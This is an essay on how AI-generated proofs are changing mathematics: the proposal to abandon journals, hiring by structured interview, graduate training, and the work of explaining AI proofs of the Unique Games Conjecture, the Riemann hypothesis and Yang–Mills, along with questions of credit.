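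The anonymous mathematician who could release ten AI-assisted papers in a semester also wants to end the journal system. The mathematician's essay, *Math is for Feeding your Family*, which Planet Musings carries in full, assumes that AI can write better than people and without limit. If so, no written work can show that its author understands anything, and journals cannot survive when the quality of a submission has nothing to do with its author's skill. The writer also dreads having to referee in proportion to the number of papers submitted.

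Calegari proposes an alternative in which mathematicians meet in workshops to understand a particular topic and earn credit by presenting parts of it to one another. Each workshop also decides how to use computing power. At the end, it publicly releases a text written partly by people and partly by AI, without external refereeing. AI companies could fund some workshops so that mathematicians can make sense of the companies' breakthroughs.

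A live presentation is harder to fake than a paper because the audience can ask questions. But workshops cannot cover nearly as much as journals do. If a week-long workshop got through ten papers, mathematicians would need more than 600 workshops to cover the papers posted in August alone. Calegari could rightly reply that most of those papers don't deserve a week of anybody's time, but then somebody would have to choose which topics get a workshop, much as editors select papers now. If AI companies paid for the workshops, they would have a large say in that choice.

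Attending a workshop is also harder than submitting a paper, which anyone can do from home. A week away takes money and may require a visa or childcare. Calegari does not insist on this plan and asks anyone who dislikes it to propose a better one and put it into practice.

### Who would lose without journals?

Mathematicians can decide among themselves what counts as good mathematics, but they can't make the rest of the university give up journals. Suppose mathematicians have abolished theirs, and a dean who can promote only one person has to choose between a chemist and a mathematician. The chemist has a list of papers in journals the dean has heard of. The mathematician has preprints, a record of workshops and letters from people the dean doesn't know. The mathematician may be the better scholar, but the dean has no easy way to tell.

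Scientists who use theorems would lose less without journals. An engineer who relies on a result mainly needs to know that it is true, and a Lean proof with a clear statement is better evidence of that than a referee's report.

Mathematicians outside famous departments would find it easier to show that their proofs are correct, because Lean checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. But they might find it harder to get anyone interested in their work. A journal editor who takes a paper seriously has to find an expert to read it, even if the author is unknown. Without editors, people would probably rely even more than they do now on authors they already know and on recommendations from well-known mathematicians.

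Journals only partly protect against this, since editors and referees usually know who the author is and where they work. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician from a family of immigrants, has hoped for decades that the culture of the field would change. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she proposes that every paper state what resources its author had. In her own statement, she lists a permanent post in a country where her family does not live, a temporary scholarship in another, and no professional AI account. Readers could use such statements to judge what someone had achieved with few resources, and journals are well placed to require them.

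Goldman would reply that the present system is expensive as well as unfair. French public research spends about €78 million a year on journal subscriptions, roughly half with the publisher Elsevier. He estimates that this money would buy a basic AI subscription for every researcher in France, with €20 million left over. But the €78 million covers journals in all fields, so cancelling the mathematical ones would save only a small part of it. Goldman admits he doesn't know how to change the way mathematicians evaluate one another.

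Giving up journals "for a while", as Calegari suggests, would hurt some mathematicians much more than others. Professors would keep the publications they already had, while someone who finished a doctorate during the break would have none and would compete with people a few years older who had some. Long delays at journals make this disadvantage slightly smaller. At a journal that takes 16 months to accept a paper, someone on a two-year contract may have to apply for the next job before hearing back, so committees that hire young mathematicians must already judge many papers that no journal has accepted yet.

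Mathematicians have expected the end of journals before. Goldman quotes one who remembered a strong feeling, when arXiv was starting, that the whole system would change completely, and who added that "actually it did not."

### Who should change first?

Individual authors are in no position to be the first to stop writing papers. Morris tells mathematicians to stop, but admits that he will go on writing them himself. He expects his publication list to remain the biggest influence on whether he gets a permanent job and grants, and if he gets tenure at his current university, his pay will depend partly on how many papers he writes. He believes that only one of his many unfinished projects offers new ideas that AI couldn't currently produce on request.

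Harlev calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if people took the time to understand and explain their results, but credit goes to whoever publishes first, so anyone who takes that time may lose the credit to someone who doesn't. After using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, Harlev spent three weeks with an adviser reworking the proof until the main idea stood out. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first.

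Harlev therefore wants organisations to change what they reward, starting with small journals and conferences, which can decide quickly. Each should state what kinds of contribution it values now that AI can prove theorems, and accept papers on that basis. They needn't agree beforehand, because Harlev expects a consensus to emerge as they try different things. Harlev also wants hiring committees to do the same in this year's job advertisements.

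Small journals, however, have little prestige to give. An author with a strong result will still send it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, and a small journal with demanding rules may receive fewer papers, though some editors might welcome that with submissions doubling. A journal that moves first can achieve more than a single department can in Pal and Park's model of hiring. Although it can't change what employers count, it can decide on its own what to print, and its readers benefit even if no other journal follows.

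Reform is therefore much easier to begin than abolition, which does little good and some harm unless nearly everyone joins in. A single editorial board could announce that it will consider a clear proof on its merits even if someone has already posted a rushed one. Harlev could then have spent those three weeks on the proof without worrying so much about who else was working on it.

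## Can conversation replace the publication list in hiring, and how should students be prepared?

Better journals would not help a hiring committee much, because a good paper no longer shows that its author understands it. One young researcher surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues has a couple of papers that are essentially write-ups of proofs that AI discovered. The researcher wrote that the results are nice and good for the CV, "but I am not proud of them." A committee could not tell from the CV that AI had found the proofs.

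*Hostages* raises the question of how to assess mathematical ability without the traditional list of publications, but does not answer it. Calegari would assess it by talking to people. According to IT之家, he thinks 30 minutes face to face is enough to distinguish someone who churns out poor work from someone who has a clear vision and can explain it. He wants candidates to say where they hope mathematics will go and to have the expertise to explain why it could get there. He expects committees to rely more on such conversations and less on written material.

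The second part of that question matters more than the first. Anyone can ask a model for an inspiring paragraph on the future of number theory and memorize it, but follow-up questions are harder to prepare for. For example, a candidate with Calegari's interests might hope to prove that many more sums like ζ(3) are irrational. A committee member could ask why nobody has repeated Apéry's argument for them. Someone who knows the subject would answer that the fractions the argument produces usually approach the sum too slowly for the size of their denominators, and could say what they would try instead.

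### What a follow-up question can reveal

Terence Tao proposed a similar test in the spring, before most of this year's famous results. At a symposium in Stanford, he said that whether a proof exists or a machine has verified it matters less than "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports. The questions matter most because a speaker can rehearse a talk without understanding it.

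In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), Glickenstein proposes questions for doctoral oral examinations that a hiring committee could also use. The examiner asks why a definition is natural and what goes wrong if one of its conditions is dropped. For a proof, the examiner asks for the main idea and where the argument uses each assumption. The student may also have to give examples at the edge of what a theorem covers, or find and repair the fault in a failed argument. Students can prepare with books, friends or AI, but they have to answer by themselves during the examination.

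The usual proof that √2 is irrational shows how quickly a conversation can test understanding. If √2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then p² would equal 2q², so p would be even. Writing p as 2k gives q² = 2k², so q would be even too, contradicting the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. A student can memorise those lines in five minutes. The examiner then asks what happens if you try the same proof on √4, which is rational. The equation p² = 4q² still makes p even, but writing p as 2k gives q² = k², which doesn't make q even, so there is no contradiction. Someone who understands the proof will find where it fails in a minute or so, while someone who has only memorised it may not find it at all.

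This makes Calegari's claim about 30 minutes more plausible than it sounds. He claims only that half an hour is enough to spot people who can't explain work they say is theirs. That is much easier than ranking ten excellent mathematicians, at least if someone in the room knows the subject well enough to ask about it.

### How much can a committee learn in half an hour?

In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, a strong paper raised the chance that a candidate was strong to only 24%. Suppose the committee also talks to the 740 applicants who have such a paper, and 80% of the strong candidates and 20% of the others pass. Then 144 strong candidates and 112 others pass, so the chance that someone who passes is strong rises to about 56%.

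That is a big improvement, but 112 of the 256 people who pass are still not strong, and the committee has turned away 36 strong candidates. A second conversation with different people would raise the chance that someone who passes is strong to about 84% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because a confident talker who charms one group of professors is likely to charm the next.

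The example also shows that a strong paper now adds little. A candidate who passes the conversation but has no strong paper has a 25% chance of being strong, about the same as a candidate who has a strong paper but hasn't had the conversation.

Real conversations may not be as accurate as 80% and 20%. Psychologists have studied job interviews for about a century, mostly by comparing interviewers' ratings with how well people later did at work. Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed this research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). For structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme, they estimated a correlation of 0.42 with later performance, the highest of any selection method on their list. For unstructured interviews, which follow no set plan, they estimated 0.19.

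A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. When interviewers rate one of two randomly chosen candidates higher, that candidate turns out to be the better worker about 64% of the time if the correlation is 0.42 and about 56% of the time if it is 0.19, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Translating these correlations into the example takes some simplification. But if 32% of all applicants pass each time, as in the original version, the results look roughly like this:

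| Kind of conversation | Strong candidates who pass | Others who pass | Chance that someone with a strong paper who passes is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Average structured interview | 71% | 22% | 51% |
| Average unstructured interview | 50% | 28% | 37% |

A structured interview predicts nearly as well as the first assumption, and an ordinary chat does much worse. Other psychologists dispute how Sackett and colleagues corrected their figures, and an influential 1998 review gave higher ones, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews came out ahead in both reviews.

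People also tend to trust their own interviews too much, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that half an hour is enough. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson had students interview other students and predict their grades. The interviewers predicted less accurately with an interview than with only background information, such as earlier grades. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly chose answers by a random rule, and none of the interviewers noticed.

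These findings apply only in part to mathematicians. Most of the research is about ordinary jobs and usually measures performance by supervisors' ratings, which are a poor stand-in for thirty years of research. Mathematicians can also ask a candidate about mathematics, rather than the teamwork and past experience that ordinary interviews cover. That makes the conversation partly a test of job knowledge, and Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between such tests and job performance. But a committee often has nobody from the candidate's speciality. Its members can tell whether a candidate explains things well to outsiders, which Calegari cares about, but they might not notice if the candidate said something false.

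The research suggests an easy improvement to his proposal. If committees ask every candidate the kind of questions Glickenstein lists, and each member scores the answers before hearing the others' opinions, the conversation becomes a structured interview. It will be less pleasant than a chat between colleagues about where mathematics is going, but committees will probably make fewer mistakes.

### Who does badly in conversation?

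According to IT之家, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University said in October that mathematicians with "rizz", slang for charm, are now in greater demand. He meant people who can explain what AI has found and use it to ask new questions. But an interview rewards charm as well as understanding.

Accents matter too. In *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, Jessica Spence and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that people rate candidates with a standard accent as more suitable for a job than candidates with a non-standard one. Mathematics is an unusually international profession, and many candidates for jobs in the United States or Britain are interviewed in their second or third language. Until now, a shy person or a hesitant speaker of English could get far with good papers. Publication lists have their own biases, but they don't reveal a candidate's accent.

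Committees can reduce these problems without giving up on conversation. They can send the main questions a day in advance and let candidates answer at a blackboard, where they can write formulas as well as talk and don't have to be witty. They can also score what candidates explained separately from how fluently they explained it, though none of these steps removes the bias completely.

Coaching is less of a problem than it seems, at least for the technical questions. A candidate can practise for weeks with a model as the examiner, but if the real questions are unpredictable enough, the only preparation that works is to learn the mathematics. Coaching is a bigger concern for the question about the future of mathematics, because a candidate can prepare one good answer and use it in every interview.

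Live help from AI is a bigger worry. Many first interviews take place by video, and a candidate could run a model that processes the call and displays answers on the screen. Calegari's conversation happens face to face, which largely solves this problem but requires someone to travel, so a department could fly in five candidates but not fifty.

### Thirty minutes or several years?

Etingof and Gerovitch also want committees to rely more on talking to people, but they propose longer contact, which they call "sustained mathematical interaction". It includes talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and working together. Someone who has worked with a student for four years knows how the student reacts when an idea fails, and no candidate can bluff for that long.

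But the people who have had this interaction are usually supervisors and collaborators, not the hiring committee, which learns what they know through recommendation letters. A letter from someone famous counts for more than one from someone the committee has never heard of, and a student with an inattentive supervisor loses out. Calegari's 30-minute interview at least gives every candidate who gets one the same chance to speak for themselves.

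However, the hard part is getting an interview. Talking to all 1,000 applicants in the example would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for everyone on the committee, so committees will still make shortlists from written applications. If they shortlist by counting papers, conversation will replace the publication list only for the few applicants with the most papers.

Pal and Park describe a proposal for that stage from a working group in theoretical computer science. Committees would look at no more than three works per applicant, then hold "chalk talks", in which the applicant explains technical work at the board. Someone with thirty papers would gain nothing from the 27 left out. Committee members could also read three papers properly and so ask better questions.

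### What did the Harvard summit recommend?

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out just before Calegari's essay, gives the most detailed advice on hiring. It sets out what 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry agreed when they met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 22 and 23 October. Their five working groups covered evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formal proof, and collaboration with AI companies.

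For decades, mathematicians have measured achievement mainly by the theorems people prove. Like Calegari, the participants think this measure can no longer capture the work the subject needs. They want the profession to stop placing primary value on being the first to prove something, particularly where AI could supply the argument with little effort.

They list other things that should count instead, including broad and deep knowledge, opening up new directions, asking good questions, and making conjectures. They also include maintaining shared projects, formalising proofs, finding new ways to use AI in mathematics, and leadership in the community. Exposition that simplifies an argument or reveals new structure would count for more as the number of new results grows.

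The participants recommend that committees value the expertise someone gained from an independent proof or real partial progress, even if AI-generated work now includes the same results. A student who spent three years on a problem in OpenAI's October release could then still cite that work. The committee would have to find out what the student learned, and a conversation is a good way to do that.

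The participants want deep mathematical expertise to remain central to hiring, but with departments accepting more kinds of evidence for it. They think departments should include the new contributions in their rubrics for scoring applicants and consider them when selecting doctoral students and postdocs. Letters of recommendation should cover them too. Applicants might also submit a statement on how they communicate mathematics, a video explaining something, or examples of exposition for different audiences.

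These documents could help with shortlists, though some are better evidence than others. A model can write a communication statement in seconds. A video is slightly better evidence because the applicant has to appear in it, but it can be scripted and the committee can't interrupt. It might be most useful as a source of questions, since the committee can fairly ask applicants about a theorem they have explained on video.

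The participants also suggest that, for now, departments might let applicants submit research statements that don't mention future plans. This fits poorly with Calegari's proposal, since he most wants to hear about the future, but there are good reasons for it. AI may solve the problems in a research plan between the application and the interview. And an applicant who describes a promising idea in writing to fifty departments has told several hundred people about it, any of whom could give it to a model.

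One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues described an example of the second danger from their own lab, which had decided to tackle some problems in the traditional way, with little AI. A graduate student visiting from another university heard about the work in progress and later privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. Nobody in the lab was surprised that AI could do it, but the respondent found it unnerving that a visitor would try without asking.

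Calegari's question and the summit's suggestion can be reconciled if candidates are asked about their plans in the interview rather than in writing. Fewer people would learn of the plans, and committee members could promise to keep them confidential. A candidate could also describe what they hope to understand, as Calegari does with ζ(3), without naming the exact statement they plan to prove next.

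The other recommendations go well beyond hiring. The participants want universities and funders to prioritize students and early-career mathematicians, and to keep ways of contributing to mathematics that don't depend on AI. They call for curated repositories of mathematics and new publication formats for databases and interactive work. They think formal proof should supplement existing practice rather than replace it. They also want departments to set up internships and flexible leave so people can move more easily between universities, industry and government.

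In a statement reposted by Planet Musings, the five organisers, who include Emily Riehl and Larry Guth, encourage departments to make whatever changes they can now. They admit that many of the changes may temporarily mean more work for faculty. This extra work is probably the biggest obstacle. Counting an applicant's papers takes a few minutes, while watching a video, reading three papers and preparing good questions takes hours. The same professors also have more papers to referee than ever.

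Young mathematicians badly want somebody to set rules. One survey respondent complained that individuals keep giving their own opinions while those who can speak officially for departments, universities, journals and funders do not. Another asked for guidance "instead of platitudes". The summit's report offers some guidance, but nobody has to follow it, and a student applying this winter can't know which departments have read it. It would help more if committees did as Harlev asks and stated in this year's job advertisements what they value, which would take almost no effort.

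### Will there be jobs to interview for?

New criteria matter less if there are fewer posts. Of the 266 people who answered the question in the same survey, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Worried people may have been more likely to fill in the survey, but the figure is still high. Some respondents fear for funding. One imagined an administrator choosing between paying for a professor's AI usage and funding a postdoc at twenty times the cost, and did not trust the administrator to choose the postdoc.

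Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful. They point out that students still come to class even though excellent lectures have been free online for years, so universities will still need people to teach. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on something else. People with mathematics doctorates who left academia have also found good jobs in the past.

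These are reasons to think that mathematics departments will survive, but they are weaker evidence of how many researchers those departments will employ. If teaching becomes the main reason to pay mathematicians, the ability to explain will matter in hiring, whatever people think of Calegari's essay. One respondent already thinks that specialising in teaching may offer better job security.

### How hiring changes what students learn

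Students prepare for whatever hiring committees reward. In Pal and Park's hiring model, deep study takes more effort than shallow study with AI, so it is worth the effort only if interviewers identify enough of the candidates who lack understanding.

Pal and Park also simulated what happens when applicants and recruiters copy whoever is doing well. When the interview caught only half of those who lacked understanding, the most talented applicants rarely learned to study deeply. They learned to do so much more often when the interview was more accurate and recruiters valued understanding highly. A sloppy interview therefore lets in the wrong people and also leads students to stop trying to acquire understanding, because they notice that they can get through without it.

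The results also depend on whether committees will hire someone with a short publication list. In the model, applicants of medium potential can study deeply or publish a lot, but not both. They will study deeply only if committees hire people who have few papers and interview well. In one example, the interview catches 90% of those who lack understanding. About 86% of the people hired then understand their subject if only the most talented applicants study deeply, and about 98% do if those of medium potential also study deeply.

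More powerful AI makes this harder. In a second version of the model, the most talented applicants can use AI to produce huge numbers of papers. Recruiters then need to value each paper only half as much as before for these applicants to give up deep study. When Pal and Park barred recruiters from hiring on the basis of such output, deep study among the most talented became more common than it had been without the extra papers. The computer scientists' limit of three works is gentler because it disregards surplus papers without punishing their author, but it still removes much of the reason to produce them.

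The model leaves out people who understand a subject but interview badly. A department that hires by conversation has to help them before they reach the job market.

### Teaching people to explain

Calegari writes that if departments are going to hire by conversation, they have a duty to train their graduate students to express mathematics better, and that they should have taken this duty more seriously all along. He also complains that many mathematicians can't explain their own work to outsiders, so some of the teachers will have to learn to do this too.

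According to news.at, Calegari wants students to get a broader overview of the subject and more training in explaining it, and he wants seminars to focus more on open questions. In a typical research seminar, a visitor presents a finished theorem for an hour, and many of the students stop following early. In a seminar about an open question, the speaker would say what they want to know, why it matters and what has already failed. Students could ask useful questions without having read the last ten papers, and they would be practising for the conversation he wants to have with job candidates.

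Such seminars need some trust, because people who fear that a listener will give their question to a model will talk only about finished work. Departments could agree that nobody gives a speaker's question to a model without asking, which fits the Harvard summit's call to update professional norms on fairness and attribution. This agreement would work well among people who see each other every week but poorly among strangers.

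Doctoral programmes are already discussing changes of this kind. In September, 24 mathematicians met at the Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). According to Pal and Park, they recommended putting less weight on the text of the dissertation and more on the defence and other assessments in person. Etingof and Gerovitch also want more oral examination in graduate education, and they outline research labs in which people think together and use AI carefully, checking its output. A student in such a lab would have to explain ideas to others most days, which is probably better practice than one examination a year.

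All the participants in the September meeting came from well-known research universities in the United States and Canada. Oral examinations take a lot of staff time, and a professor at one of these universities may have five students to examine while a colleague elsewhere has thirty. If only rich departments have enough staff to train people to speak, hiring by conversation will favour their graduates even more than hiring by publication list does.

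Students should also learn how large language models work. *Hostages* proposes teaching this to both pure and applied mathematicians, along with research topics in the mathematics of AI. This would take time from other courses, but someone who knows how a model produces text can better judge when to doubt it.

### What do students lose if they struggle less?

Calegari wants students to learn more broadly, and AI makes that easier by getting them past obstacles quickly. But people learn to explain a proof largely by struggling with it. Someone who has tried to prove that √2 is irrational, and has wondered why the argument doesn't also work for √4, can answer when an examiner asks about it. A student who got the proof from a model may have read every line without considering that question. Departments therefore can't simply replace practice in proving things with practice in talking about them.

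Tao, an enthusiastic user of AI in research, writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that it will be crucial to restrict AI "quite tightly" in training young mathematicians, because producing correct homework doesn't achieve the goal of that training. A student who hands a routine calculation to AI may never learn how to do it, whereas a professor already knows how.

Psychologists call this handing over of mental work cognitive offloading. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) wants graduate education to manage it and to aim for what he calls intellectual agency, in which students have technical competence and independent judgement, understand what they are doing, and take responsibility as members of a shared mathematical culture. Managing offloading is more realistic than banning it, since nobody can supervise what a student does at home. It also allows the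 breadth that Calegari wants. A student might work through the main proofs of one subject without AI and use AI freely to explore a second.

Students would still have little time. A character in *The Dialectical Theorem* estimates that it usually takes three to five years of hard work to internalise a first deep piece of difficult mathematics, which is most or all of a doctorate. Under Calegari's proposals, students would have to do that, acquire an overview of the rest of mathematics and learn to explain it. The obvious way to make room is to ease the pressure to publish before graduating, but departments can do this only if the people who hire their graduates stop counting papers.

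Supervisors can start preparing students sooner. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues wrote a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general case of an earlier result. AI could have done them easily, but the respondent learned a lot from the project, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could finish them in an afternoon. A journal might no longer want the resulting paper, but the student could talk about the work for half an hour.

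## Who should explain mathematics found by AI, and who gets the credit?

Departments that start hiring people for their ability to explain mathematics will have plenty of work for them. Most of the October manuscripts are still very hard to read, and AI systems have produced more proofs since. Mathematicians use the word "digestion" for turning a correct but opaque proof into one that people understand and can use. According to CNA, Tao uses the word to mean absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context.

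Calegari wants departments to give jobs to people who explain mathematics found by AI. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he also wants mathematicians to make AI's results their own and not leave the glory to technology entrepreneurs, because the results rest on thousands of years of human work. The German wording for "make their own" could mean claiming the results or learning them as thoroughly as if you had found them yourself. Learning them that well is harder than claiming them and can take experts weeks or months, as two of this autumn's proofs show.

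### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes it as a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule that specifies which colour the point at one end must have, given the colour of the point at the other. The rules may conflict, and the aim is to obey as many as possible.

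The same puzzle can use numbers, where only the remainders after division by a prime p matter. Take the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 1. Adding the first two gives x₁ − x₃ = 2, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three can hold.

If all the equations in a connected system can hold together, you can find a solution quickly. The value of one unknown determines all the others, so you need at most p guesses. Khot suspected that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few equations conflict with the rest. In Dana Moshkovitz's version of the conjecture, from a talk abstract reproduced on Planet Musings, some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, but finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard if p is large enough. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that researchers believe have none.

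The conjecture has practical consequences. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a fast method that guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, with two colleagues on some of the papers, proved a weaker form of the conjecture. They showed that the puzzle is hard when about half of the equations can hold together, rather than 99%. OpenAI's October release contained a proof of the full conjecture, with Lean code.

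Moshkovitz then spent several weeks of a sabbatical in Berkeley working through the proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad, other colleagues and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, thinks she probably now understands it as well as anyone. She gave two whiteboard talks in Berkeley and scheduled a two-hour version for 4 November in Austin, with the first hour on background and the second on the new construction.

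Lean had already settled whether the conjecture was true. Moshkovitz set out to give other experts a "mental map" of the proof, and she calls its main innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code turns a string of bits into a much longer one by recording, for every possible selection of the bits, whether the selection contains an odd number of 1s. A noise test compares the entries for two selections that differ slightly, so each comparison involves only two unknowns, like the equations in the conjecture. But if the original string has many 1s, a small change to the selection flips the entry about half the time, so it is far from obvious that the code can pass such a test.

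She also picks out a simple quadratic expression that behaves "like a linear" one, and a probability bound that uses the harmonic numbers (1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on). People working on other problems can now try these tools without first reading the whole proof.

Very few people could have done this work. Moshkovitz and Khot had studied the conjecture for well over a decade, and their jobs as professors let them spend weeks on somebody else's proof. A doctoral student who did the same would have little to show a hiring committee, which is why Calegari connects this work to jobs.

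### From 17 million lines to a proof for humans

On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 175,187 files of Lean code, without a paper. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 035* that eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about such code. He asked whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

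Within a day, members of the Lean community had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge had not proved an easier statement by mistake. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that in his own checks at the University of Waterloo, all the files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

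Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a compact version of the code and a more readable one on 25 November. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* puts the original at 17.4 million lines, so the compact version, at 76,000, is under 0.5 per cent as long. It passed six kernels the next day. Evidently most of the original code was unnecessary, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called it "full of garbage".

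CNA gives the length of the proof as roughly 250,000 pages, a figure that comes from Alpöge's remark about a machine-written text version. He later said that the number was a joke he had not expected people to take literally. But he also wrote that he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as he could, so it is unclear whether a document of that size ever existed. Either way, the figure does not show how long a readable proof has to be.

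The overall plan of the proof is much shorter. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into three parts. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the distribution of primes up to x never differs from what is expected by much more than √x. The arithmetic part shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x throughout long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out. The analytic part shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed that limit. So there can be no zeros to the right of the line and, because the zeros are symmetric about it, none to the left.

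The hard part is the limit. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein explains the main argument in 15 steps, and a central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large. This helps because, for example, a whole number divisible by 1,024 and between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0. Apéry used a similar conflict between size and divisibility to prove that ζ(3) is irrational.

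Rubinstein also wrote a longer guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the announcement, experts could explain why the limit implies the hypothesis, but they still depended largely on the Lean code for the limit itself.

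| Version | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code, 20 November | About 17 million lines | The whole proof |
| Sernau's readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | The whole proof |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | The whole proof |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Leaves thirteen statements to prove |
| Expositions reported by Root.cz, 1 December | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | Attempt the whole proof, but nobody independent has reviewed all of either |

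In an interview recorded before the announcement, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that people might fail to understand a machine's proof either because nobody has explained it well enough or because it is too complicated for a person to read in a lifetime. This proof was shortened quickly, which suggests that bad explanation was much of the trouble, though nobody can be sure until someone has written out the arithmetic part.

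According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warns that his summary of them "might make zero sense". But if he had waited until he understood everything, the code would have stayed secret for months, and Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz would have had nothing to work on.

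### The debt that solvers leave behind

Cohn titled his essay on AI mathematics after "technical debt", the programmers' term for writing messy code to save time and leaving the cleanup for later. He regards open problems as invitations. Anyone who takes one up benefits from the guidance of the people who posed it, and in return helps them understand the solution and poses new problems when possible.

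Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for many years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution taught people a great deal and opened up new work he could join. But he thinks an impenetrable solution is barely progress, even if its author meant well.

An unreadable manuscript can affect mathematicians even if they ignore it, which programmers often cannot do with bad code. Once a machine has settled a problem, a person who later finds a clear proof gets much less credit for it. Cohn expects this to change, perhaps quickly. Until it does, a company can take the credit for the answer and leave others with the less rewarding work of explaining it.

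### Whose work did the machines use?

Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that in August OpenAI published ten results with a statement on its responsibility to mathematicians, in which it acknowledged concerns about attribution. In September, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author of their work on fluids because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

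The evidence is firmer for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand such results. The physicist David Gross led the group for the Yang–Mills proof, with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

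In November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relies. Their criticism carries more weight than a rival's would, because OpenAI had chosen them and they agreed that the mathematics was right.

The finding supports Calegari's view that AI results rest on human work, but also exposes a weakness in his proposal. People whose papers OpenAI failed to credit want the company to name them, and they gain little if mathematicians announce that the result belongs to everyone. A young mathematician could even be worse off if a general tribute to thousands of years of human effort replaced a citation that might have helped in a job application.

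Digestion can also help with credit. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean code for the Riemann proof uses. Alpöge traced his approach to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. People who work out why a proof succeeds are well placed to notice whose ideas it uses, so explaining AI proofs may be one of the best ways to restore missing credit.

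### Credit, use and duty

If the argument from inheritance is about credit, it would also deny mathematicians credit for their own theorems, including Calegari's, because those depend on earlier work too. Andrew Wiles relied on other people's mathematics to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and everyone still considers the proof his.

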